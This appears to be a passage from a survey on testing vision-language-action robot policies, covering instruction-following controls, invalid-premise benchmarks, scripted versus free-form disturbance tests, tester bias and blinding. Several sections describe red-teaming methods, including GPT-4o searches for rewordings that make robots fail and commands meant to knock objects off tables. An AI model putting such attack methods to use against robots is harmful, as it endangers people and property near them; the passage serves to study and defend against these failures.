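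VLAs do use language in some tasks. In the LIBERO-Goal tasks, ten goals share one starting scene, so a policy can't identify the goal from the image alone. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) contrasts the results above with evidence that paraphrasing an instruction can badly damage performance on these tasks. Paraphrasing would have no effect on a policy that ignored the words.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both findings. On LIBERO-Goal, altered instructions often triggered another behaviour from the training demonstrations, even when that behaviour did not satisfy the request. The words seem to work like a label that selects a rehearsed movement. In another test, the policy chose the wrong object but tracked it correctly when it moved. A robot could therefore pass the sliding-cup test from the previous section even if it followed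 the wrong cup.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions determine which task a robot performs and, separately, whether it moves at all. They ran six VLA checkpoints on LIBERO-Goal from identical starting states and changed only the instruction. With an empty instruction, the robot moved in every episode, and five of the six checkpoints often completed a task nobody had asked for. For two versions of GR00T, the instruction determined which task the robot performed, but the robot moved even when the instruction was infeasible.

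### Controls for instruction-following

To find out whether a robot uses a command, the tester should keep the scene fixed and change only the words. Suppose a blue and a green cup stand in the same two places in every trial, and the team runs 20 rollouts with each instruction:

| Instruction | Blue cup on shelf | Green cup on shelf | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the blue cup on the shelf" | 18 | 0 | 2 |
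| "Put the green cup on the shelf" | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Empty | 16 | 1 | 3 |

In these invented results, the policy had a 90% success rate on the first instruction, but it put the blue cup on the shelf almost regardless of what the tester typed. The team can see this only because it recorded which cup moved. If it had recorded only success or failure, the policy would seem, from the second row, to have trouble handling green cups.

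Swapping the cup named in the instruction tests the policy's use of language better than leaving the instruction blank, because both cups are legitimate targets. A blank command is unlike anything in ordinary use, so a strange response to one may be weak evidence of how the robot handles real sentences. The team also needs a few rollouts with only the green cup on the table. If the policy can't put that cup on the shelf, it lacks the skill, and the swap hasn't tested its use of language.

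*LA4VLA* (2026) reverses the control by keeping the instruction fixed while removing the image or replacing it with one that doesn't match. It uses short commands with a measurable direction, such as moving an object to the left. If the predicted direction changes with the image, the policy is probably taking its direction from the image.

### A failed task is not a refusal

When a tester asks for a red cup that isn't there, an empty shelf at the end of the rollout doesn't show whether the robot stayed still, as it should, or reached for the blue cup and dropped it. Hou and colleagues call the second pattern *failed persistence* and built a simulated benchmark to detect it.

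Researchers altered LIBERO tasks to create 1,413 commands with invalid premises. Some commands are self-contradictory, while others name an absent object, describe a false spatial relation, or require something physically impossible. For each rollout with an invalid command, the researchers ran the same policy from the same starting state with the valid command. They then examined cases where the policy succeeded with the valid command but failed with the invalid one, so task difficulty alone could not explain the failures.

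Two of their measures show what the arm was doing in those failures. The approach ratio compares how far the gripper closed in on the original target in the two rollouts:

approach ratio = distance closed with the bad command / distance closed with the valid command

The approach ratio has a maximum of 1. Movement reduction is 1 minus the ratio of average movement size in the two rollouts, with a minimum of 0. A robot that stayed still in response to a bad command would have an approach ratio of 0 and a movement reduction of 1. The table gives all values in per cent, and its last two columns cover only the failures described above.

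| Policy | Success with valid command | Original task completed despite bad command | Approach ratio in failures | Movement reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 68.7 | 37.0 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 74.1 | 17.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 67.7 | 19.9 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 58.6 | 19.2 |

OpenVLA completed the original task least often under a bad command, but this doesn't necessarily mean it was the most cautious policy. In its failures, the gripper still covered an average of over two-thirds of the usual distance to the original target. Individual failures varied widely, and some may look much more like stopping. The measures describe only movement, so they can't show whether a policy detected the conflict internally.

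π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of rollouts when the instruction contradicted itself, against 95.0% with the matching valid commands, but in 59.0% when the instruction asked for something physically impossible. These figures fit the idea that the words act as a label, since a contradictory sentence may still contain enough familiar words to select the usual movement.

Hou and colleagues also added a sentence telling the policies to check the premises and hold back if they found a conflict. For OpenVLA, this lowered completion of the original task under bad commands by 5.4 percentage points, but lowered success with valid commands by 20.2 points. For π0-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. The sentence seems to have disrupted these policies generally. The contrast with the planners makes sense, because a language model has learned to follow standing instructions, while a VLA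 has mostly learned to pair short task descriptions with movements.

Training a policy to stay still has had partial success. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on inputs that contain no task, such as empty or nonsense instructions. The policy no longer completed tasks on such inputs, but it still sometimes moved, and it also started moving when given infeasible instructions.

### Rewordings that make robots fail

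A robot should carry out a reworded command without asking a question or refusing, so an ordinary success rate is a suitable measure, provided that the new wording still describes the same task. Researchers have used language models to write many such commands. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, gave GPT-4o an image of the robot's surroundings and a short task name, such as "open drawer", and asked for instructions that would challenge the robot. Their system generates five sets of instructions and keeps the most varied set. A simulated robot then tries each instruction, and the system includes the ones it fails to carry out as examples in the next request to GPT-4o.

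The comparison instructions came from two existing benchmarks. CALVIN has 400 instructions that crowd workers wrote for 27 tasks, and RLBench has instructions built from templates. 3D-Diffuser, a policy trained on these benchmarks, succeeded in 90% of rollouts with CALVIN's own instructions and 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, its success rate was 79% with the original instructions and 3% with generated ones. OpenVLA, which was trained on recordings of real robots, picked up a simulated can in 76.0% of rollouts with the benchmark's instruction and 30.8% with generated ones.

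The crowd workers were describing tasks, not trying to make a robot fail, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o outperformed human testers. The drop combines the effects of deliberately difficult wording and unfamiliar wording, because 3D-Diffuser had trained on the crowd workers' sentences. When Karnik and colleagues had GPT-4o simply rephrase the CALVIN instructions, success fell to 66.9%. Much of the drop therefore came from new wording alone.

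Many of the instructions that failed were in ordinary English. "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" never worked for opening a drawer, possibly because "yourself" meant the robot and the training sentences never addressed it that way. OpenVLA succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can". Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in the instructions OpenVLA failed on.

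Generated instructions can also be wrong. The paper lists "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" under a task called "push into drawer", with a score of 7.29%, but elsewhere discusses it as an instruction to open the drawer. If it belonged to the pushing task, the robot may have failed only because the instruction asked for something else. People need to check such instructions before counting low scores as policy failures.

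### Q-DIG

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DIG, a method meant to make the search produce more varied and believable instructions. Q-DIG sorts instructions into eight styles, including step-by-step directions, slang, rare words and unnecessary adverbs, and keeps an archive with one place for each style.

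Each round starts with an instruction from the archive. GPT-4o sees the instruction, an image of the starting scene and a target style, and writes new versions. A simulated robot attempts the task several times with each one, and a language model decides which style it belongs to. The new instruction enters the archive if the place for its style is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. For an instruction with success rate *p*, the score is

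J = p(1 − p)

J is highest, at 0.25, when the robot succeeds half the time, and falls to 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. Sentences that always fail score 0 because they may be nonsense or describe another task. However, this means the search also discards sensible sentences that the robot never manages to follow, which a developer would want to know about.

To check whether the generated instructions sounded natural, Srikanth and colleagues showed 40 people the start and end of five tasks and asked them to rank three instructions by how human they seemed. Q-DIG's instructions had an average rank of 1.67 (1 is best), compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasings and 2.24 for instructions from Embodied Red Teaming. On a seven-point scale, people also rated Q-DIG's instructions about one point higher than Embodied Red Teaming's, but not significantly higher than the rephrasings. The participants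 also wrote their own instructions, including one per task that they thought would confuse the robot. The study reports no robot results for these, so readers can't compare human attempts to cause failure with the algorithm's.

The team then ran some of the sentences on a physical Kinova arm that had learned to push a can from 50 demonstrations. Q-DIG had found them in a simulated copy of the set-up. Each result covers ten trials:

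| Instruction | Simulation | Physical arm | Physical arm after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | not reported |
| Variant 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Variant 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Variant 3 | 4 | 5 | not reported |
| Variant 4 | 10 | 10 | not reported |

The extra training used the same demonstrations, but paired some of them with other sentences from Q-DIG. The improvement on variant 1 is too large to plausibly be luck, while the change on variant 2 is a single trial. The score also depends on where the search runs. For variant 1, four successes in ten give a score of 0.24, close to the maximum, but a search on the physical arm would have scored the same sentence 0.

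Training on varied sentences also helped other policies in simulation, though Q-DIG's sentences were not always the best. OpenVLA-OFT's average success over original and unseen instructions rose from 76.9% to 82.1% with Q-DIG's sentences and to 87.3% with Embodied Red Teaming's. For π0.5, plain rephrasings worked as well as either. More natural-sounding sentences are useful for testing but aren't necessarily the best training data.

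### Changing the command during a rollout

In the benchmarks above, the robot receives its command before it moves. If a tester changes the command while the robot is moving, the change has no effect until the policy computes its next action chunk, as when a tester moves a cup.

The demonstrations may also lack the step of putting the blue cup down first, as in the invented cup test. Srikanth and colleagues point out that common training datasets attach one to three instructions to each demonstration, all describing the same movement. The training data may therefore pair "pick up the green cup" with many empty grippers but never with one holding a blue cup.

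A control can help show whether the robot fails because the command changed or because it is already holding the wrong cup. In some rollouts, the robot would start with the blue cup in its gripper and the command about the green cup. If it fails there too, it probably doesn't know how to put the blue cup down first. If it succeeds, its failures in the other trials probably come from not responding to the change of command. The tester should also vary whether the new command arrives before or after the grasp.

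The most important change of mind a robot must handle is a person telling it to stop. A VLA receives "stop" as an instruction like any other, and there is little reason to expect that policies that moved every time the instruction was blank would obey it. A physical stop button halts the arm regardless of how the policy handles language.

### Harmful requests

When a tester asks for something harmful, the robot should refuse, so a higher success rate is a worse result. Karnik and colleagues had GPT-4o write commands that would make objects fall off a table, and they show simulated episodes in which 3D-Diffuser carried them out. Objects also fell when the command was neutral, such as "Rotate the blue object 10 degrees clockwise, keeping it in place". These examples come without a rate, but they show that filtering out dangerous commands would not prevent every dangerous movement.

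A robot that doesn't carry out a harmful command may have lacked the skill rather than refused. Testers should therefore pair each harmful command with a harmless one that requires much the same skill. If the robot can push a cup to a mark near the edge of the table but keeps still when told to push it over the edge, the tester has some evidence of a refusal. If it can do neither, the tester has learned only that it is bad at pushing cups. Attackers can jailbreak robots that run on language models, so a robot that refuses one plainly worded harmful command may not refuse others.

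Yeke and colleagues distinguish their harmless commands from those in benchmarks for harmful ones. *EAsafetyBench*, for instance, tests whether a filter can tell malicious instructions from safe ones, and *SafeAgentBench* tests whether planners avoid a range of hazards. These benchmarks evaluate the command or the plan, but a safe plan can still go wrong when a robot arm carries it out.

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harm arising from innocent commands. They kept each LIBERO instruction unchanged and placed a hazardous or fragile object where the arm was likely to pass or close its gripper. An algorithm then moved the object towards the arm's path for up to ten rounds, stopping if the unsafe event occurred. The event occurred in 95.5% of rollouts for π0.5 and 64.9% for OpenVLA. Most of the unsafe rollouts either completed the task or involved contact with one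 of its objects, so a success score would count some of them as good results. The percentages come from scenes that the algorithm had arranged to cause unsafe events, so they do not show how often such events happen in ordinary scenes.

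## Scripted and free-form tests

Testers can repeat a typed command exactly, but they can't push a cup in exactly the same way twice. A scripted protocol keeps the pushes as similar as possible so that the team can compare results. In a free-form protocol, testers give up that control so they can try whatever seems likely to make the robot fail.

### A test card

A team can write a scripted disturbance on a single card. This one is for the invented cup test, in the version where the tester slides the cup away from the approaching gripper:

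| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put the cup on the shelf", with one blue cup on the table |
| Start | Cup upright on mark A, handle towards the robot's base, overhead light on |
| Trigger | The fingertips first come within 10 cm of the cup, and a computer beeps |
| Direction and distance | 15 cm to the robot's left, from mark A to mark B |
| Speed | 15 cm per second, so the slide lasts one second |
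| Method | One push with a flat stick, then the tester withdraws the stick |
| Repeats | 20 slides, 20 nominal rollouts and 20 empty gestures, in random order |
| Success | Cup upright on the shelf, gripper clear of it, within 90 seconds |
| Also record | Whether the beep sounded, drops, retries, and the first step that failed |
| Void trial | The tester tips the cup or misses mark B by more than 2 cm; repeat it and report how many there were |

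Nguyen and colleagues publish similar cards for their undisturbed tasks. The card for the mug-on-coaster task requires the mug to start upright and clear of the coaster, allows the robot 20 seconds, and gives the office's address and the time of day, 8 pm. In *Traj2Action* (2025), researchers marked objects' starting positions in invisible ink. Visible tape would also help the tester, but it could give the policy a clue about where to reach.

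Many papers describe disturbances much more briefly. The evaluation protocol in *ProxiDex* (2026), a study of robot hands, groups cluttered backgrounds, brief occlusion and "mild pose perturbations during execution" into a single setting. The phrase does not specify the direction, distance or timing of the perturbations.

Testers record drops and retries on the card because the success criterion doesn't count them. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, show a simulated rollout in which π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which the benchmark counted as a success. To detect such differences, they measured how long successful rollouts took, how far the arm travelled, how jerkily it moved and how much the gripper opened and closed. They found policies that had similar success rates under the same disturbance but behaved very differently.

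The beep matters because a policy may never get close enough to the cup to trigger the slide. Suppose a weak policy reaches the cup in only 10 of 20 rollouts and succeeds in 7 of them despite the slide. Its success rate is 35% over all 20 rollouts but 70% over those with a slide. If the team counts only rollouts with a slide, the weak policy looks better than a stronger one that always reaches the cup and succeeds in 12 of 20, or 60%.

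### What varies when a person follows the card

Even a careful tester takes a moment to react. If the gripper approaches at 10 centimetres per second and the tester starts pushing 0.3 seconds after the beep, the fingertips have moved from 10 to 7 centimetres from the cup. If the slide takes 0.7 seconds instead of the one second specified on the card, the cup moves more than 40% faster. The cup may also turn so that its handle points elsewhere, and the stick may cover it from a different angle. The arm approaches a little differently each time, and the slide can come early or late in an action chunk.

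A team can't remove these differences, but it can film the slides and report the speeds and distances the tester achieved. If the slides were faster in one group of trials than in another, readers can judge whether this explains a difference in success.

Some researchers regard the variation as too large. *DynamicVLA* (2026), which tests how robots handle moving objects, includes disturbances in simulation but not in its physical tests, because the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the strength of the push and the contact for each method. *DynamicWAM* (2026) uses machines to move the objects, including conveyor belts, turntables, inclined rails and remote-controlled vehicles. This makes the motion more repeatable, but a machine moves a cup more smoothly than a person in a hurry would, and no human arm enters the camera's view.

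People are useful when researchers want varied disturbances. For *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), an operator pulled a cup on a rope at different speeds and in different directions while researchers recorded training demonstrations. In a comparison of two policies, the same variety could make the test easier for one of them, for example if its cups moved more slowly.

A simulator can remove the variation altogether. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice from the same starting state. The second run repeated the first run's actions exactly until the gripper entered a set area around an object. Then one thing changed, such as the position of the target or the camera, and the policy had to continue from there. The team tested fourteen policies on the same 8,000 pairs of runs and counted every case, including those in which the gripper never reached the set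 area.

Pairing rollouts shows changes in both directions that partly cancel out in the overall success rate. The success rate of MolmoAct2, the best policy, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, as 1,336 successes became failures and 264 failures became successes. A team can't replay a rollout on a physical arm exactly up to the moment of the push, so the closest it can come is to start disturbed and undisturbed rollouts from the same marks and mix their order.

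The drawback of a precise card is that it tests only one version of a disturbance. Zhang and colleagues gave each kind of change two fixed settings, and π0.5's success rate under a camera shift differed by 35.6 percentage points between them. If a team's card had included only one of these settings, its conclusion about how well π0.5 handles a moved camera could have depended on which one it chose.

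### Free choice of task in RoboArena

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, let evaluators at seven universities choose both the scene and the task. All of them used the same type of Franka arm with the same type of gripper, mounted on a movable table. One comparison ran as follows:

1. A central server picked two of seven generalist policies at random and gave the evaluator only the addresses of the computers running them, not their names.
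2. The evaluator arranged objects in front of the robot, wrote an instruction and ran the first policy until it finished or ran out of time.
3. The evaluator put the scene back as closely as possible and ran the second policy with the same instruction.
4. The evaluator gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice in writing.

The evaluator could change everything for the next comparison. The instructions included uncapping, unplugging and dusting things, and evaluators often also changed the lighting, tablecloths and camera angles.

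The preferences contain information that the scores miss. In 11% of comparisons, the two did not match. In one pair, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but the evaluator preferred the one that hadn't turned to some plastic food halfway through.

The evaluators chose tasks freely. Their job was not to make the policies fail, and the protocol had no instruction to move objects during a rollout. Atreya and colleagues use "adversarial evaluators" to mean people who might submit false ratings to distort the ranking. The results therefore show how free choice of task works in physical tests, but they include no measurements of free-form attacks.

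Making the protocol adversarial would raise a fairness problem. An evaluator can reset the scene between two policies, but a tester who reacts to the robot's movements can't disturb both policies identically, because they move it differently. Repeating a disturbance invented against the first policy would put that policy at a disadvantage, since the disturbance would suit its weaknesses. Randomizing the order would spread this disadvantage evenly over many comparisons, but individual comparisons would still be less informative. The policies also run on remote servers, which adds a delay. Atreya and colleagues found the delay negligible for objects that stay still, but expect that faster-moving tasks may need local computers.

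### From preferences to a ranking

With seven policies there are 21 possible pairs, and some pairs may meet only a few times. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, combines the results into one ranking. It gives every policy a strength θ and assumes that

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Two policies of equal strength each win half the time, and policy A's probability of winning rises towards 1 as its lead in strength grows. A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

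Suppose policy A beats policy B in 15 of 20 comparisons, and B beats policy C in 12 of 20. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so θA − θB = ln 3, or about 1.10. B's odds against C are 3 to 2, so θB − θC = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A therefore leads C by about 1.50, and the model predicts that A would beat C about 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If A then won only 13 of 20 comparisons with C, no set of strengths would fit all three results exactly, and the fitted strengths would be a compromise among them.

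The strengths indicate only which policy is likely to win a comparison, so a policy that fails nine times in ten can still rank first if the others are worse.

The model also assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which isn't true when evaluators choose their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore added task difficulty. For a group of similar tasks, a policy solves the task with probability

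q = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + ψ − τ))

where τ is the difficulty of the group and ψ is an adjustment for how well this policy does on it. A wins if it solves the task and B fails, so

p(A beats B) = qA × (1 − qB)

The full model averages this over all groups, weighted by how common each group is. It infers the groups from the preferences, so nobody has to label the tasks.

An adversarial tester shouldn't make a test as hard as possible, because policies that almost always fail are hard to tell apart. Suppose each comparison gives policies A and B one trial each. If A solves a moderately hard task 60% of the time and B 30%, A alone succeeds in 42% of comparisons and B alone in 12%. Under a disturbance so severe that they succeed 2% and 1% of the time, one policy succeeds while the other fails in only about 3% of comparisons. A still succeeds twice as often, but the team would need hundreds of comparisons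 to notice.

Atreya and colleagues checked the resulting ranking against a much larger set of trials. After each of the 612 comparisons, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The reference ranking ordered the policies by their average progress scores across all these rollouts. The ranking from paired preferences matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. Even 100 comparisons gave a good match.

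The reference ranking favours the free-form method because it comes from the tasks the evaluators chose and includes the rollouts they compared. The scripted method had to predict results on those tasks from 17 fixed ones. The experiment does show that a few paired comparisons can substitute for running every policy on every task, but it is weaker evidence that free choice gives a better ranking for tasks neither method has tried.

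### Two tracks, two rankings

Nguyen and colleagues ran both free-form and scripted tests in *RoboColosseum*. In the Open Track, evaluators made up 5,699 tasks across the 124 sites and ran two unnamed systems on each, much as in *RoboArena*. In the Fine-tune Track, which produced the first section's table of success rates after training, a card specified the instruction, objects and success criterion for each task. Both tracks tested the five VLAs on three types of robot.

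The rankings from the two tracks barely agreed. The table compares them by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Five policies form ten pairs, and two unrelated rankings would put about five of those pairs in the same order. For the last column, Nguyen and colleagues split the Open Track's sites into two random halves, ranked the systems from each half, and measured how often the two rankings agreed.

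| Robot | Correlation between tracks | Pairs in the same order, out of 10 | Agreement between halves of the Open Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | −0.20 | 4 | 59% |
| Franka | −0.40 | 3 | about 85% |
| Bimanual-YAM | 0.20 | 6 | about 85% |

On the Franka, π0.5 came last of the five in the Open Track but first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second place to last. On the SO-101, chance may explain much of the disagreement between the two rankings, since two halves of the Open Track hardly agreed. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the other two robots, although the split-half figures also include the general-purpose AI models.

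The tracks also differ in training and scoring. The Open Track used versions of the policies trained on large collections of demonstrations for each type of robot. For the Fine-tune Track, the team started from the base versions and trained them on only 100 demonstrations of each task, so "π0.5" refers to a differently trained policy in each track. The Open Track ranks policies by success and the Fine-tune Track by progress scores. The Fine-tune Track also has only five tasks per robot, so a single task can change the ranking. On the Franka, MolmoAct2 put a marker in a holder in 88% of rollouts but never opened the drawer, while LingBot-VLA v2 always opened the drawer but never put the marker in the holder.

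Nobody interfered with the robots in either track, so the reversals can't show whether scripted and free-form disturbance tests would rank policies differently. They do show that a ranking may not hold when both the tasks and the training change. If a company fine-tunes a policy on cups and then tests it against sliding cups, the result is weak evidence of how the original version would respond to disturbances in an unfamiliar kitchen.

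When only the disturbance changes, rankings can be much more stable. In *LIBERO-MAX*, 88 of the 91 pairs of policies kept the same order when the mid-task change was added. These rankings average over eight kinds of change, and individual policies handled some kinds much worse than others. X-VLA lost 52.4 percentage points when the target or its destination moved, but only 1.2 points from changes in appearance and clutter.

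To find out whether the choice of protocol affects the ranking, researchers would have to compare testers who follow cards with testers who improvise, using the same trained policies, robots and tasks. Neither *RoboArena* nor *RoboColosseum* made that comparison.

### What scripts miss

A script makes a result repeatable. If a policy recovers from the slide in 8 of 20 rollouts and a later version recovers in 16, the team can attribute the improvement to the new version with some confidence, because the test stayed the same. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their free-form design makes it hard to change one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, and they recommend running smaller targeted tests alongside it.

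But a card contains only what its author thought of. One *RoboArena* evaluator told a robot to "do absolutely nothing", and it moved anyway. A list of pick-and-place tasks would not have included that instruction. Testers without a card can also follow up on what they see. If the arm hesitates when a tester's sleeve brushes the shelf, the tester can brush the shelf again. A tester with a card has to move on to the next step.

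Free-form testers may miss failures too. Majumdar and colleagues point out that human red teaming of language models covered only some of the possible problems. Similarly, a tester who finds early on that the robot loses cups pushed to the left may spend the rest of the session pushing cups to the left, and so record many failures that are mostly the same one.

### Exploring first, then repeating

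A team can get the benefits of both methods by using them in sequence. In the first stage, testers try whatever they like within safety limits while cameras record, and they note each failure that their actions seemed to cause. The team then writes a card for each promising case. In the second stage, testers follow the cards to repeat every case on new rollouts, mixed with nominal ones.

The second stage is necessary because a failure during exploration may not be caused by the tester. The policy in the invented cup test failed 2 of 20 undisturbed rollouts. If a tester tried 60 different disturbances once each and none had any effect, about six rollouts would still fail, and the tester would probably attribute each failure to the disturbance.

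Suppose the tester's notes include "dropped the cup when I tapped the shelf" and "missed the cup when I moved the lamp". The team scripts both disturbances and runs each 20 times. The robot fails 14 times with the tap and 3 times with the lamp. The tap exposes a real weakness, but the lamp failures are about what the robot's nominal failure rate would produce. The team should report only the new rollouts, because it chose the original two trials for having failed.

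When a team compares two policies, exploring against only one of them fills the cards with that policy's weaknesses and makes the other look better than it is. The team can avoid this by spending equal time exploring against each policy and then running both on all the cards. Even then, the results measure performance on disturbances that testers found interesting, not on the accidents of a typical day.

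Nobody seems to have published a study that carries out both stages with people disturbing a physical arm, though several come close. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) collects situations in which policies went wrong in simulation, then tests whether policies can recover from them. In one situation, the robot fails to grasp a bowl but still moves its empty gripper to the plate. These are real failures, but they come from the policies' own mistakes, without a tester.

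In *ROBOGATE* (2026), an algorithm first tries 10,000 simulated scenes spread evenly over the possible settings, then another 10,000 near the boundary between success and failure. Srikanth and colleagues took instructions that an algorithm had found in simulation and repeated them on a real arm. A team could use human testers in the first stage, then have somebody else repeat their discoveries to learn which ones still make the robot fail.

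## How the tester changes the result

A card can specify the size and timing of a push, but the result still depends on who carries it out. Yakefu and colleagues noticed this in ordinary tests, where nobody interfered with the robot. With the same objects, task and policy, the measured success rate could swing between 0% and 100% from one run of a test to the next. To find out how much the testers contributed to this variation, they had three kinds of people test the same policies on two tasks.

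*Experienced testers* had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to place the objects the same way. *Uninformed testers* read the task instructions and started right away, using only common sense to set up the scene. *Adaptive testers* had developed the policies and wanted them to do well.

The adaptive testers got the best results. They placed objects in ways that looked random but depended on which positions had worked in earlier rollouts. On a task with a box, they found a "sweet spot", a set of positions and angles from which the policy was more likely to succeed, and kept returning to it. The uninformed testers' results were the least stable, probably because they sometimes put the box in the sweet spot by accident and sometimes where the policy usually failed. The experienced testers came closer to a fair test, though people find it hard to reproduce a spread of positions by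 hand.

The adaptive testers had both a motive and expert knowledge, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also covers only two tasks. Still, it is good evidence that a person can change a success rate considerably without touching anything during a rollout.

Yakefu and colleagues adopted a photograph overlay, which has the tester match each starting scene to the opening frame of a demonstration kept out of the training data. Results were more stable with this method than with experienced testers. Because every policy starts from the same few scenes, developers could tune a policy to them, though the team had not seen this happen.

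### The same skill in reverse

An adversarial tester watches the robot and notices which object positions affect the result, as the adaptive testers did, but moves the objects to where the policy fails instead of where it succeeds.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran one shirt-folding policy five times from each of five starting layouts, and it succeeded in 18 of the 25 rollouts. It succeeded every time from three of the layouts but in only 3 of 10 rollouts from the other two. A tester who used only the first three layouts would have reported a 100% success rate, while one who used only the other two would have reported 30%.

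An adversarial result can be correct for the layouts the tester chose, but it may not describe the policy's average performance. It is therefore hard to interpret unless the team reports how the tester chose the positions.

When a tester finds a bad position, the team can photograph it, and somebody else can use the photograph overlay to restore the scene and repeat the trial. This works only for the start of a rollout, and a push in the middle still depends on how the tester does it.

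### Biases and their directions

Testers can distort an adversarial test in several ways, often without meaning to:

| Source of bias | What the tester does | Effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the outcome | A developer picks favourable positions, or a tester who gets credit for failures picks unfavourable ones | Up for the developer's policy, down for a policy that the tester wants to break |
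| Learning over a session | Finds out which pushes work and repeats them | Down as the session goes on |
| Fatigue | Pushes more slowly and tries fewer new ideas | Usually up as the session goes on, though careless resets can move it either way |
| Gentler disturbance of a favoured policy | Slides the cup 12 cm instead of 15 | Up for the favourite |
| Stopping after a striking failure | Ends the session when the robot does something dramatic | Down |
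| Lenient scoring | Counts a tilted cup as upright | Up for the favourite |

Learning and fatigue usually have opposite effects, but a team can't assume that they cancel out, because a tester might learn most in the first ten minutes and tire only after two hours.

Stopping early can distort a result more than people might expect. Suppose a policy fails in a share p of its rollouts, and each of many testers stops at the first failure. A tester who sees a failure in the first rollout records a failure rate of 100%, and one who first sees it in the fifth records 20%. The average of the testers' recorded rates is

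p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

If a tester ends each session at the first failure, the average of the sessions' failure rates will be too high. For a policy that fails 20% of the time, that average is about 40%. The team could correct for this by dividing total failures by total rollouts across sessions, but that doesn't help much if it has only one session. Fixing the number of rollouts in advance avoids the problem.

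Leniency can affect decisions other than the final score. The invented test card lets the tester void a trial if the push goes wrong, and a tester who wants the policy to succeed may be quicker to find fault with a push after the robot fails. A tester may also decide when a rollout ends. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested generalist policies in simulation and on physical robots. The simulator stopped each rollout at a fixed time limit, whereas a person decided when to stop the physical robot. On a task that required turning a mug the right way up, the physical robot had the higher success rate. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the physical recordings, their success rate fell to a similarly low level. An operator who knew which policy was running could let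 a favoured policy run a few seconds longer.

### How teams blind the tester

Blinding mainly addresses the biases that favour one policy over another. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, describe a procedure called the *Grouped Blind Ensemble* protocol:

1. A computer divides the policies at random into groups of about four to eight and replaces their names with aliases.
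2. For each task, it puts all the trials for one group into a shuffled queue.
3. The operator runs whichever policy comes next and records whether it succeeded.
4. The operator rests before starting the next group.
5. After the last trial, the computer restores the names and adds up the results.

Wang and colleagues ran 10 trials of each policy on each of four tasks, so a group of four policies would take 160 trials. The rests limit fatigue, and the shuffled queue spreads its effects across the policies in the group. Comparisons between groups are less reliable because the groups run at different times.

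Wang and colleagues call the procedure double-blind and say that it separates running the policy from judging the outcome. But in their step-by-step description, the operator does both. If operators work out which policy is running, they can influence both the trial and its score. The experiments compare ways of training policies, not blinded and unblinded operators, so they don't measure how much bias the protocol removes.

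Another approach is *interleaving*, in which the operator runs every policy from one starting layout before moving on to the next. Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *The Gaussian Is Enough*, used it to compare five versions of a large behavior model, a generalist policy trained on recordings of many tasks. The operator ran the five versions in random order from each layout without knowing which was which. The comparison took 1,250 rollouts, 50 per version on each of five two-armed tasks. Changes in the light, wear on the robot and lapses in the operator's attention should affect all the versions about equally. The TRI LBM Team also ran blind, randomised trials, with 50 rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition and about 1,800 in total.

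Policies should be compared within the same session. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 shirt-folding rollouts from four starting layouts. After the laboratory was reorganised, they ran it eight more times from the same layouts, and it failed every time. If they had tested one policy before the reorganisation and another after it, they could easily have blamed the second policy for failures caused by the change in the room.

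In *Mulligan* (2026), the operator runs every policy from the same 50 starting layouts, and the labels that hide the policies' names change with each layout. If the labels stayed fixed, an operator who had seen "policy C" fail five times might expect it to fail again, even without knowing which policy it was.

*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (Kim, Yeom et al., 2026) compares five versions of π0.5, four of which had also learned to predict how a scene would change. The team grouped the trials into matched blocks, each with one instruction and one layout, which the operator restored from a photograph. Each version had three trials per block, in rotating order and under an anonymous label. The policies start each prediction from random numbers, which the team also matched. The final comparison has 28 blocks and 420 trials.

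The team also excluded five blocks in which a pot's lid started on the mat, because the operator couldn't reproduce those layouts reliably. They did this before scoring, so the scores couldn't influence which blocks they dropped. However, the lid was on the mat in 25 of the 100 pot demonstrations, and the physical comparison has no data on how the policies handle that case.

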